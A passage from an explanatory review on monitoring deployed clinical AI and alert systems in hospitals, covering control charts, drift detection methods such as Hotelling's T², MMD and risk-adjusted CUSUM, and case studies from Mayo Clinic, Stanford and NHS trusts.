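These figures assume Poisson counts with no weekday pattern, and hospital data often break both assumptions. Suppose the average of 40 comes from 48 alerts on each weekday and 20 on each weekend day. Most weekend days would have 21 alerts or fewer and raise a false alarm. Losing a ward on a weekday would lower the count from 48 to 36, which looks normal on a chart centred on 40. Weekly totals avoid this problem because every week contains the same seven days, although public holidays still affect them. The hospital can also compare Mondays only with other Mondays. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes an AI-filtered reminder for shingles vaccination and leaves weekends out of its plot of response rates, because the few alerts on those days made the rates vary widely.

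Alerts also come in clusters. If each patient who triggers the tool sets off four alerts at once, 40 alerts come from only ten patients, and the standard deviation doubles to about 12.6. Limits based on 6.3 would then raise a false alarm on about 15% of days. Counting patients instead of alerts corrects the limits but makes the lost ward harder to detect. With the ward missing, the weekly total is only 2.1 standard deviations low, because the 280 alerts represent 70 independent events.

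The chart also needs a baseline average from a period when the system was working properly, and even a good baseline goes out of date when the number of patients changes.

### Tests on past alert records

*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) was the first study of this kind in a commercial record system. It covered 226 alert rules at Oregon Health & Science University over five years, a total of 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one rule active for one month). An expert looked at a plot of each rule's alerts and picked out 21 candidate anomalies. The team then searched edit histories and work logs and questioned the analysts and pharmacists who maintained the rules. Four candidates were malfunctions, eight were expected changes, and nine remained undecided. Neither users nor analysts had previously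 noticed any of the four malfunctions.

| Alert | What happened | Effect on alerts | Found by control chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the standard order set for enoxaparin, a blood thinner | A new drug list contained the real drug entry instead of the dummy entry that triggered the alert | From 60–100 a month to fewer than 10 | Yes |
| Give the flu vaccine before discharge | Nobody switched the rule back on for two winters | None in those winters | No, too seasonal to chart |
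| Record the height of blood cancer patients | The hospital discontinued the clinic's department code | Fell to zero | Yes |
| Prescribe an antiplatelet drug in coronary artery disease | Somebody edited the list of drugs that suppress the alert | At least doubled from about 200 a month | Yes |

The enoxaparin fault would have passed two of the simpler checks. The dummy entry was still a valid code, and the alert never stopped completely because a few doctors had saved the entry in their personal lists. In the antiplatelet fault, the edit added drugs that should have suppressed more alerts, but the number of alerts rose, and the pharmacy specialists could not explain why.

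The control charts used four tests:

- one point more than three standard deviations from the average
- two out of three points more than two standard deviations away on the same side
- eight points in a row on one side of the average
- six points steadily rising or falling.

Only 154 of the 226 rules had a history stable enough to chart. Among these, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 anomalies the expert had picked, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 rules the expert considered normal, so the positive predictive value was 29%.

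Both percentages measure agreement with the expert, who had also picked eight harmless changes. Of the 62 flagged rules, only three had a confirmed malfunction. The true number could be higher, because eight others were among the undecided cases and the team did not investigate the 44. The test for eight points in a row detected 14 of the 18 anomalies. It detects small, lasting changes well, but a harmless change such as a growing clinic can also trigger it.

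Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will find one or two malfunctions a year. This is probably an underestimate, since a rule that has never worked shows no change on a plot. Some cases were left undecided because the team examined them late, when edits had overwritten earlier versions of the rules and some of the changes were up to five years old. The team expected such anomalies to be much easier to explain in near real time, and proposed a dashboard that would update the charts automatically.

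To detect changes faster, Liu, Wright and colleagues built a statistical model, described in *Change-Point Detection for Monitoring Clinical Decision Support Systems*, that estimates a separate level for each day of the week. When a count looks unusual, the model uses the next day's count to distinguish a one-day spike from the start of a lasting shift. The team tested it on 14 rules from a large teaching hospital, with 22 known changes. The average detection delay was 3.3 days when the model was allowed to flag 1% of normal days by mistake, and 1.2 days when it was allowed to flag 5%. Even 1% is a lot in practice, because a hospital that checked 200 rules every day would get about two false alarms a day.

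In simulations, the method clearly beat the alternatives when the number of alerts doubled, halved, rose by half or fell by a third. When it rose by a fifth or fell by a sixth, all the methods performed close to chance. Losing the ward in the example above reduced alerts by a quarter, which lies between the detectable and the nearly undetectable changes.

Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, compared six detectors on four alerts with known malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Five of the six found the faults in reminders for lead tests in children and for pneumococcal vaccination in adults with weak immune systems:

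- a Poisson changepoint model
- ARIMA, which predicts each value from earlier ones
- a hierarchical divisive changepoint model
- a Bayesian changepoint model
- SHESD, which looks for outliers after removing seasonal patterns.

The sixth, E-Divisive with Median, found the fault in the amiodarone reminder, whose count had declined slowly. Ray and colleagues' abstract doesn't list any detector as having found the fault in the fourth alert, which recommends aspirin for coronary artery disease. A hospital that relied on any one of these methods could therefore miss a fault that another would find. Running several together would probably catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. These four alerts can't show how many more false alarms to expect, because they were chosen for having failed.

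*Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes a later comparison by Pellet and colleagues on safety problems in health IT systems, such as invalid order cancellations. In that comparison, a regression model that adjusts as new data arrive performed better than traditional control charts.

### The surge of sepsis alerts in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how a change in patients affects alert counts when the software stays the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, tracked Epic's sepsis model in four health systems and aligned the figures by the week of each system's first COVID-19 case.

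| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. A chart of raw alert counts would have shown the shift late, because one week after the first case the number of alerts had hardly changed, even though the share of patients with an alert was already rising.

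A chart of shares, or p-chart, allows for the number of patients. If the normal share is p and there are n patients, the limits are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

With the first-case week as the baseline, p is 9.4%. For all 24 hospitals together, the upper limit a week later is about 10.3%, and the actual share was 10.6%. A single hospital has fewer patients, so its limits are wider. An average-sized hospital in this group had about 290 patients in the second week, which gives an upper limit of 14.5%, just below that week's average share of 15.2%. The true limits should be somewhat wider, because a patient who triggers an alert today is likely to trigger another tomorrow.

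Such an alarm would have correctly signalled a change, but it could not have shown whether the model was malfunctioning. Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to the cancellation of planned operations, which left sicker patients in the hospitals. They did not measure the model's accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been right. Even correct alerts take up nurses' time, and the usual sepsis response, designed for bacterial infection, may not suit patients with COVID-19.

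The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had said there were too many. The pause relieved the nurses but also stopped any correct warnings. Without accuracy figures, nobody can tell whether it left patients better off.

### Current practice at Mayo Clinic and Stanford

Routine monitoring is still uneven. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which, in 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after putting it into use, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports interviews in which staff at most institutions described ad hoc methods. One informatics specialist recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything,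 and that the first step was to check each tool at least once a year.

Mayo Clinic began systematic monitoring of its own radiology algorithms in spring 2024. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme for 17 of them, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline or measure organs on scans. Every day, software emails IT staff about technical failures and high memory use. Every week, the team reviews dashboards and control charts of run counts, failures and changes in the scans or patients. The limits for run counts come from earlier calendar years. An annual review of each algorithm combines these data with its users' opinions.

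The weekly counts showed that two algorithms had dropped to zero runs. One, which maps nerve pathways on brain scans, normally ran about 29 times a week. It received scans according to a text description attached to each series of images, and that description had changed. Support staff ran it on request until the team corrected the routing rules. The other, which outlined the prostate for radiotherapy planning, stopped receiving scans after the technical architecture changed. Mayo retired it because a different model was already available for the task.

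A chart of total runs would have hidden both failures, since 29 runs are about 0.3% of the weekly total. Separate charts are harder to interpret for rarely used algorithms. Some at Mayo run only three or four times a week, and one that averages four will have a week with no runs by chance about once a year. Before the programme began, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing.

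Mayo also counts how often radiologists accept, reject or send back an algorithm's results. The counts for one algorithm rose suddenly because a new user who wanted the results of a kidney stone tool kept responding to the body composition results listed beside them. The AI was working correctly, and the team improved its user training materials. These counts are probably the closest measure of actual use, but they miss radiologists who use a result without pressing a button.

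Another fault took much longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines the arteries supplying the brain failed on a growing number of scans in 2024. When it failed, specialists had to do the work from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. They reported failures one at a time, and each looked different. The running average failure rate stayed below 5% while the monthly rate climbed for much of the year. At the annual review, the team compared scanner types and found that many failures came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which often produced images that were too large or slices that were too thin. The team changed the routing rules to exclude such scans and began work on a new model. Tracking the weekly failure rate for each type of scanner might have revealed the pattern months earlier.

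Cook and colleagues report that automated monitoring finds problems earlier than before, but they give neither a false alarm rate nor a typical detection delay. Other hospitals can copy the checks but can't predict from this account how much work the alarms will create.

Stanford Health Care monitors the system integrity, performance and impact of its AI tools, according to *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025). System integrity covers the checks in this section, which are whether the tool is available, whether it produces errors while running, and whether changes to other hospital software have affected it. Performance is whether the output stays accurate, and impact is whether the tool still benefits patients and staff. Each monitoring plan also names who must act when a measure changes. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals with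 fewer resources may struggle with the cost.

Stanford applies the framework to ChatEHR, which lets language models work with a patient's whole record. By early 2026 the hospital had built seven automations on it, each for a fixed task such as checking whether patients are eligible for transfer. For every automation, Shah and colleagues track response times, error codes, the number of records processed and the amount of text the model handles. A sudden fall in text per patient could be a useful warning sign that part of the record no longer reaches the model.

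ChatEHR also has a chat window where clinicians can ask their own questions, and users opened 23,000 sessions in its first three months. Stanford counts the window's daily users, sessions, errors and timeouts, but it can't use an appointment list or patient census to work out how many questions to expect. If use falls by a quarter, a fault may be stopping the window from opening on some computers, or clinicians may have lost interest, and someone has to ask them which it is.

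## Detecting shifts in inputs and outputs without labels

Alert counts can stay normal while a model works on patients or images unlike those it was trained on. A monitor can look for this without labels, before outcomes are known, by comparing the model's inputs and its scores or findings with those from a period when the model worked well. With enough cases, finding a difference is fairly easy, but telling whether it matters to patients is much harder.

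### Choosing a reference period

Guan and colleagues describe data monitoring as a comparison of two distributions. The monitor calculates a measure of difference, δ, and raises an alarm when

δ(reference inputs, recent inputs) > ε,

where ε is a limit fixed in advance. In laboratory data, a difference can come from a new batch of reagent, a new analyser, different coding or a different mix of patients, according to *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*. Home monitoring adds another source. Models that use continuous glucose readings depend on both the sensor and the habits of the person wearing it, as Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, point out.

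The choice of reference period determines which changes the monitor can detect. If the average age of patients rises by two months every month, a comparison with the previous month will probably never raise an alarm, even though the average rises by six years in three years. A fixed reference period would reveal this, but one taken in summer will produce alarms every winter, so the reference should cover a full year or come from the same season as the data being checked.

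### Turning an image into one number

For a single measurement such as lactate, a monitor can compare medians or whole distributions. A chest X-ray has too many pixels for this, and one pixel means little by itself, so the monitor must first summarise the image.

It first passes the image through a neural network that converts it into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds of numbers describing the image's appearance. Similar images get similar lists. The network can be general-purpose, so the hospital doesn't need access to the clinical AI's internals.

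*Principal component analysis* (PCA) then shortens the list. It finds the weighted combination of the numbers that varies most across the reference images, then the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A few dozen of these components usually account for most of the variation. Parallel analysis is one way to decide how many to keep. It retains only components that explain more variation than the corresponding components of random data. The monitor standardises each component by subtracting its reference average and dividing by its standard deviation.

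*Hotelling's T-squared* combines the component scores into one distance from the centre of the reference cases:

T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m).

Here x is the list of scores for one case, m is the list of average scores in the reference period, and S is the covariance matrix, which shows how much each score varies and how the scores vary together. Standardised principal components are uncorrelated in the reference data, so T² is the sum of their squares. An image that scores 1, −2 and 0.5 on three components has a T² of 1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.25.

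The covariance matrix matters more when T² is calculated from raw measurements. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, two measures of red blood cells, normally rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.9, a patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has an unremarkable T² of 2.4. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one and 1.5 below on the other has a T² of 45, although each result is ordinary by itself. T² can therefore detect a feed that mixes up two patients' results, which checks on single values would miss.

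The same formula can test whether a whole batch has shifted. The monitor replaces x with the batch average and multiplies the result by the number of cases. Suppose a new scanner shifts one of 27 components by half a standard deviation. The T² of a single scan, which averages 27 without the shift, rises by only 0.25 on average. For a batch of 100 scans, T² rises by an average of 25, from 27 to about 52. Without a shift, it would exceed 47 in only one batch in 100 if the scores follow a normal distribution.

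### Two-sample tests

A test on batch averages can miss a change that keeps the averages the same, such as when half the scans become brighter and half darker. Two-sample tests check for any difference between two distributions.

For data with many dimensions, a common choice is *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It uses a similarity score that is close to 1 for nearly identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones:

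MMD² = average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new cases.

If both batches come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To estimate how large a value chance alone could produce, the monitor pools the cases, randomly splits them into two groups and recalculates the result, repeating this perhaps 999 times. If nine of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 9) ÷ (1 + 999), or 0.01.

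| Method | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | One number, such as lactate or a risk score | Misses changes in how two measurements relate |
| Chi-squared test | Categories, such as ward or scanner type | Needs enough cases in every category |
| Hotelling's T² | Single odd cases, or a moved average across related measurements | Batch averages can hide a change in spread |
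| MMD | Embeddings and records with many fields | Needs many cases and doesn't name the variable that changed |
| Classifier test, which trains a model to tell old cases from new | Complex differences that a simpler test might miss | Needs a separate set of cases for training |

These tests can't help until enough cases have accumulated. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, created artificial shifts in chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system and applied MMD to a combination of image embeddings and model outputs. When they drew 40% of a sample from men only, the test detected the shift with 4,000 images, but with 500 it missed even the largest shift they tried. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

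Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients. With 4,000 images, the test detected a shift when extra patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the sample, but extra patients aged 65 and over had to make up 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. A hospital should test its monitor on the groups it cares about most, because overall sensitivity can be high even when sensitivity for one group is low.

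### Monitoring outputs with a risk-adjusted CUSUM

Outputs are easier to summarise than images, since an image reader may return only "yes" or "no" for each finding. But the share of positive results depends on who the patients are. If more elderly patients come for X-rays, a correct AI will report more calcified arteries. A *risk-adjusted CUSUM* accounts for differences between patients and checks outputs case by case instead of waiting for a full batch. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) developed the method in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* to track deaths after operations, and the same mathematics works for any yes-or-no result.

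The monitor needs an expected probability, p, that the AI will return a positive result for a particular patient. It can get this from a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no results, fitted to the AI's own past outputs with age and sex as predictors. The question is then whether the odds of a positive result, p ÷ (1 − p), have been multiplied by some factor R. If they have, the probability becomes

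Rp ÷ (1 − p + Rp).

Each new output is evidence for or against such a change. A positive result (y = 1) is R ÷ (1 − p + Rp) times as likely after the change as before it. A negative result (y = 0) is 1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp) times as likely. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into scores that can be added:

score = y ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp).

The running sum is

new sum = max(0, old sum + score),

and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit, h.

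Suppose the AI normally reports a finding in 10% of similar patients, and the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds (R = 2). Then 1 − p + Rp is 1.1, so a positive result adds 0.693 − 0.095 = 0.598 to the sum and a negative result subtracts 0.095. While nothing has changed, the average score is −0.026 per case, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. If the odds double, the probability of a positive result rises to 18.2% and the sum climbs by about 0.031 per case. At that rate, reaching a limit of 4 would take 4 ÷ 0.031, or roughly 130 cases. The true average is about 110 cases, because the floor at zero discards some negative scores. When nothing is wrong, this chart raises a false alarm about once in 2,500 cases.

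Without the floor, 1,000 normal cases would take the sum down to about −26, and after a fault it would need almost 1,000 more cases to climb to 4. *Debate*, a paper on how to monitor surgeons, explains that the floor is needed so that a run of good results does not delay the detection of later bad ones.

Risk adjustment also gives surprising results more weight. A positive result adds 0.67 if the AI was expected to report the finding in 2% of similar patients, but only 0.29 if it was expected in half of them. Rare findings still take longer to monitor because they produce few positive results. At 2%, the chart takes about 540 cases to reach the limit of 4 after the odds double, by the same division. A second chart, with R = 0.5, is used to detect missing findings. It is also slower, taking about 270 cases for a finding normally reported in 10% of patients.

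The limit does not have to be 4. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) mentions earlier work on hospital outcomes that used 3.5, which would reduce the simple estimate from 130 cases to 114 but cause more false alarms.

### FAMOS at two NHS trusts

The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) applies these methods to commercial AI tools. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested it at two large NHS trusts and published the results in September 2026 as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. FAMOS is part of a platform made by Newton's Tree, a London company that employs some of the researchers.

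"Federated" here means that each hospital processes its own data and sends only aggregated, non-identifiable results to a central dashboard. The X-rays stay on the hospital's network, but a supplier or regulator could still use the dashboard to compare how a tool behaves at different sites and see whether a problem is local.

The researchers collected stored chest X-rays taken before September 2024 and ran them through two commercial AI tools. The suppliers did not update either tool during the study. The researchers chose the scans to fill quotas for age, sex, season, inpatient status, type of view and visible artefacts. The platform processed 898 scans at site 1 and 564 at site 2, and results appeared on the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after a scan arrived. That is fast enough for live use, but drift takes far longer to detect because it shows only over many scans.

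#### Unusual images

FAMOS used a network called RAD-DINO to turn each scan into an embedding, then used parallel analysis to select 27 principal components, which held 88% of the variation. To set the limit for Hotelling's T², the researchers drew 1,000 random resamples of the scans, found the 90th percentile of T² in each, and took the 95th percentile of those 1,000 values, which was 53.3. If the scores had followed a normal distribution, about two of the 898 scans would have exceeded this limit. Instead, 78 did, so a limit from a textbook formula that assumes normality would have been badly wrong.

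The 78 flagged scans are not evidence of drift, because a limit slightly above the 90th percentile of a set of scans will flag slightly under a tenth of that set, whatever their condition. To detect drift, a live monitor would have to set the limit using reference scans and then check whether more than the usual share of new scans exceeded it.

The flagged scans tended to look unusual. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the 78 had real quality issues, though their breakdown covers only 66 (85%). Of these, 43 showed poor positioning, 16 an implant or medical device and 12 an artefact, with some scans in more than one group. Staff can correct poor positioning by repeating the X-ray, but a patient with a pacemaker will always have an unusual image.

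#### Drift signals

For each finding, the researchers predicted the AI's output from the patient's age and sex, then ran risk-adjusted CUSUM charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. They set each limit by simulating 5,000 runs without drift, so that a chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study.

Most findings stayed stable. One tool began to report diffuse upper airspace opacity more often than expected, and calcification of the aortic arch and an unfolded aorta less often. The other reported mediastinal masses more often.

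Nobody checked whether the extra or missing findings were correct, so these four signals don't show that either tool got worse. Some may be due to chance, since the researchers ran many charts and did not correct for how many they ran. Others may reflect patient differences that age and sex don't capture, or the way the researchers selected the scans.

#### Readers who agreed more over time

FAMOS also tracked how often people accepted the AI's results. Four readers at each site reviewed 18 scans in each of ten sessions over three months, and could accept a result only if they agreed with every finding in it.

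At site 1, where the readers were experienced reporting radiographers, agreement started at about 72% and showed no trend. At site 2, where the readers were senior trainee radiologists, the odds of agreement rose by about 8% per session (p = 0.02). In the fitted model, agreement there rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth.

Rising agreement could mean automation bias. The trainees fitted the reviews around clinical duties and on-call work, while the radiographers had dedicated sessions. But the trainees may have learned when the AI was right, or received easier scans later on. Without correct answers for the scans, the study can't separate these explanations. No reader's individual CUSUM chart crossed the limits at either site, and one reader at site 2 came to agree with the AI less.

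#### How far the results go

The study shows that one platform can monitor two suppliers' tools inside hospital networks. It does not show that the platform would catch a malfunction, because the researchers used stored scans and did not introduce any known faults. The platform also kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the data from site 2 were gone by the time the team tried to extract them, so all the results on images and drift signals come from site 1. With the same limit, a hospital that investigated an alarm two months later would also find the data gone. Before switching a monitor on, a hospital should therefore decide how long to keep its data.

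### The objection that most shifts are harmless

Hospitals change constantly, and a sensitive test will detect many changes that do not affect a model's accuracy. If most alarms are of this kind, staff will learn to ignore them.

Kore and colleagues found a large real example in 239,235 chest X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their test on images and outputs detected the first wave, with some delay, while the model's AUC barely changed. They argue that such an alarm is still a useful reason to re-evaluate the model. The stable AUC is only partly reassuring, because it covered 14 established findings that did not include COVID-19, and the correct answers came from software that read the radiologists' reports.

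*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes four tabular datasets on which five standard detectors all reacted strongly although accuracy had not fallen meaningfully. However, the threshold for a meaningful fall was about 4.8 percentage points, and a hospital might consider a four-point loss harmful.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can raise an alarm over a change that doesn't affect a model's outputs. The study used two chest X-ray models that describe each image internally with 1,024 numbers and calculate 18 outputs from them. Because there are far more numbers than outputs, the internal description can change in many ways that leave the outputs the same. The researchers made six such changes, and every output stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places. A monitor on the internal description raised an alarm all six times,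 while a monitor on the outputs never did.

Badea and colleagues then distorted the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The monitor on the internal description raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, and the output monitor in 52%. To see which signals predicted harm, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much this score worsened. The internal description predicted this no better than assuming the average damage every time.

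Output monitoring is not the better choice for every purpose, because a signal from the internal description performed best when the researchers measured harm as a loss of AUC. The distortions were also artificial, and both models fell short of the team's preset quality standard, though two better-performing models gave the same result for changes that left the outputs unaffected. Badea and colleagues conclude that an alarm should state what it measures. An alarm about images is a reason to inspect the scanner and the data feed, while evidence of damaged predictions may justify recalibrating the model or returning to an earlier version.

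Correcting for the wrong type of shift can make a model less accurate. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work in which researchers mistook a change in the inputs for a change in how common the disease was, and recalibrated the model in a way that made its predicted probabilities less accurate.

### D3M: using disagreement to find damaging shifts

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that tries to ignore harmless shifts. The method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), relies on many slightly different models being able to fit the same training data about equally well. These models agree when the training data clearly determines the answer and disagree when it doesn't, which is also when the deployed model is more likely to be wrong. If a new clinic for healthy young adults shifts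 the inputs, all of these models still predict a low risk, so D3M should not raise an alarm.

The method has three stages:

1. *Train.* The developer gives the model a final layer that produces a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one.
2. *Calibrate.* D3M takes a random batch of familiar cases that were not used for training and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it. It records the highest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the model's normal predictions. It repeats this for 1,000 batches to learn how much disagreement is usual.
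3. *Deploy.* D3M calculates the same figure for each new batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 90% of the calibration values.

Suppose the highest disagreement exceeds 8% in only one familiar batch in ten. A new batch that reaches 12% would then raise an alarm. The monitor needs neither labels nor the original training data, so a hospital doesn't have to keep another institution's patient records.

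Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days. They used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, in batches of 200 patients. In one test, they trained the model on earlier patients and applied it to successive half-years up to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other methods. In another test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing numbers of patients over 85 to the test data. Performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the decline about as well as the best alternatives.

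The test over time is more informative than the age test because it contained the harmless changes that D3M is meant to ignore. Every method detected the change in age, which was far more extreme than most hospitals would see.

D3M is unreliable with small batches. On a public set of heart disease data with a known loss of accuracy, it detected the loss 38% of the time with 10 cases, 25% with 20, 69% with 50, 93% with 100 and 99% with 200. These results include only versions of the monitor whose false alarm rate on familiar data was below 10%, so a hospital would need to check its own version's false alarm rate before relying on it.

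The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the relationship between the inputs and the correct outputs has not changed. A unit error breaks this assumption. If it multiplies lactate values by nine, every version of a sepsis model may classify the patients as gravely ill, and D3M could detect no disagreement. The method also requires a specially built final layer, which a hospital can't add to a supplier's closed product.

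### Harmful shifts at seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for real changes in data that had worsened a model's performance. The model predicted death in hospital within two weeks, and the data covered 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Two of the researchers also worked on D3M, and the two studies may include some of the same patients.

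After trying several detectors on artificial shifts, the team chose to apply MMD to the model's outputs.

| Change | Did the monitor detect a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients younger than 65 | Yes, and more strongly the younger they were |
| Men or women only | No |
| Admission from a nursing home or another acute care hospital | Yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes, but not in the opposite direction |
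| Upgrade to a more sensitive troponin test | No |
| Fewer BNP tests (for heart failure) or D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at one hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Not overall, but yes for April 2020 when the team compared 14-day windows |

A new laboratory method for the troponin blood test caused no detectable shift, but a change in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests did. Checks on units and typical values could miss the change in ordering, because the results that still arrive look normal. Tracking the share of patients with no result would reveal it.

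Subasri and colleagues then used the known outcomes to measure how much the shifts worsened the model's performance. The changes in BNP and D-dimer testing lowered the AUC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. For patients with diseases of the nervous system, the BNP change lowered it by 0.26. The exact figures are uncertain because the margins of error reflect five retrainings of the model and do not allow for chance in small groups of patients. The detector can't tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, so the team needed the outcomes to determine that these shifts were harmful.

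During the pandemic, the team also used detected shifts to trigger model updates, and reports that this raised the AUC by 0.44 over the unchanged model. That gain is hard to interpret because an AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less, which is close to guessing. Yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups the team reported.

### Malfunctions that leave inputs and outputs looking normal

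A locked model that receives the same kind of data will produce the same kind of output. If the only change is in how those data relate to patients' true outcomes, comparing inputs or outputs cannot detect this change. Suppose a new treatment halves the risk of death from pneumonia, while patients arrive with the same symptoms and test results as before. A model that used to predict a 20% risk correctly will still predict 20%, although the true risk is now 10%. D3M would miss this too, since every version of the model learned from patients who had the old treatment.

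Missed cases and extra false alarms can also cancel out, which leaves the share of positive results unchanged. Opposite changes in different groups of patients can have the same effect. If an AI that flagged 10% of patients on each of two equally large wards starts to flag 15% on one and 5% on the other, the overall share stays at 10%. *TRIAGE* recommends monitoring subgroups for this reason. A separate chart for each ward would show both changes.

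Mixed-up patient identities are even harder to detect. If a fault attaches one patient's lactate result to another patient's record, T² or MMD may detect combinations of results that rarely occur together. But if the fault swaps two patients' complete sets of results, both patients get the wrong score even though every combination is realistic and the scores have their usual spread.

Shift detection also misses a fault that was present from the start, as with the alert rules that had never worked, and the first alarm may come when somebody repairs the fault.

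## Measuring accuracy once outcomes are known

Patients' outcomes can expose malfunctions that leave a model's inputs and outputs looking normal. A measured fall in accuracy is the most direct evidence of a malfunction, but it comes late because a hospital has to wait for labels and then collect enough of them. Treatment prompted by the AI's alerts can also distort the measured accuracy.

Few teams publish how accurate their models are in use. According to the review *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, about two-thirds of the studies done after a sepsis model went live did not report this. Of the three that did, one reported that accuracy improved and two that it declined markedly.

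### Discrimination, calibration and subgroups

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the usual measure is the AUC. A fall in the AUC often means that the model has lost useful information, for example because an input no longer arrives. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. If a fault halves every predicted risk, the AUC stays the same, but a ward that acts on predictions above 10% now gets alerts only for patients whose actual risk is above 20%.

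Checking calibration reveals that kind of error. The simplest check divides the number of events that occurred by the number the model predicted. A more detailed check is the *calibration slope*, which analysts get by fitting a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log odds of the predictions. The ideal slope is 1. With a slope of 0.7, a tenfold difference in predicted odds corresponds to only a fivefold difference in actual odds, so the predictions are too extreme.

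Subgroup results show who bears the errors, which an average can hide.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The figures below cover validation before launch, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

| System | AUC | Calibration slope | Usual wait for labels |
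|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Risk of a bad outcome, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

In the first two systems, the slope clearly fell within six months while the AUC barely moved, so a team watching only the AUC would have noticed the problem later. The falling slopes were also more closely associated with missing inputs than with changes in patient demographics, which is another reason to check data feeds first.

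### How long a fall in accuracy takes to detect

Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 85% to 75%. A hospital wants a 5% false alarm rate per check and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of patients with the condition that it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²,

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.85 and 0.75, n is about 91.

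Only patients with the condition count towards the 91, so if 5% of patients have it, the hospital needs results for about 1,820 patients. An emergency department that sees 100 patients a day reaches that number in 18 days, but a clinic that sees 100 a week needs 18 weeks. If labels take another eight weeks, the clinic learns of the decline after six months. In the first 18 weeks alone, the model misses about nine patients it would previously have caught.

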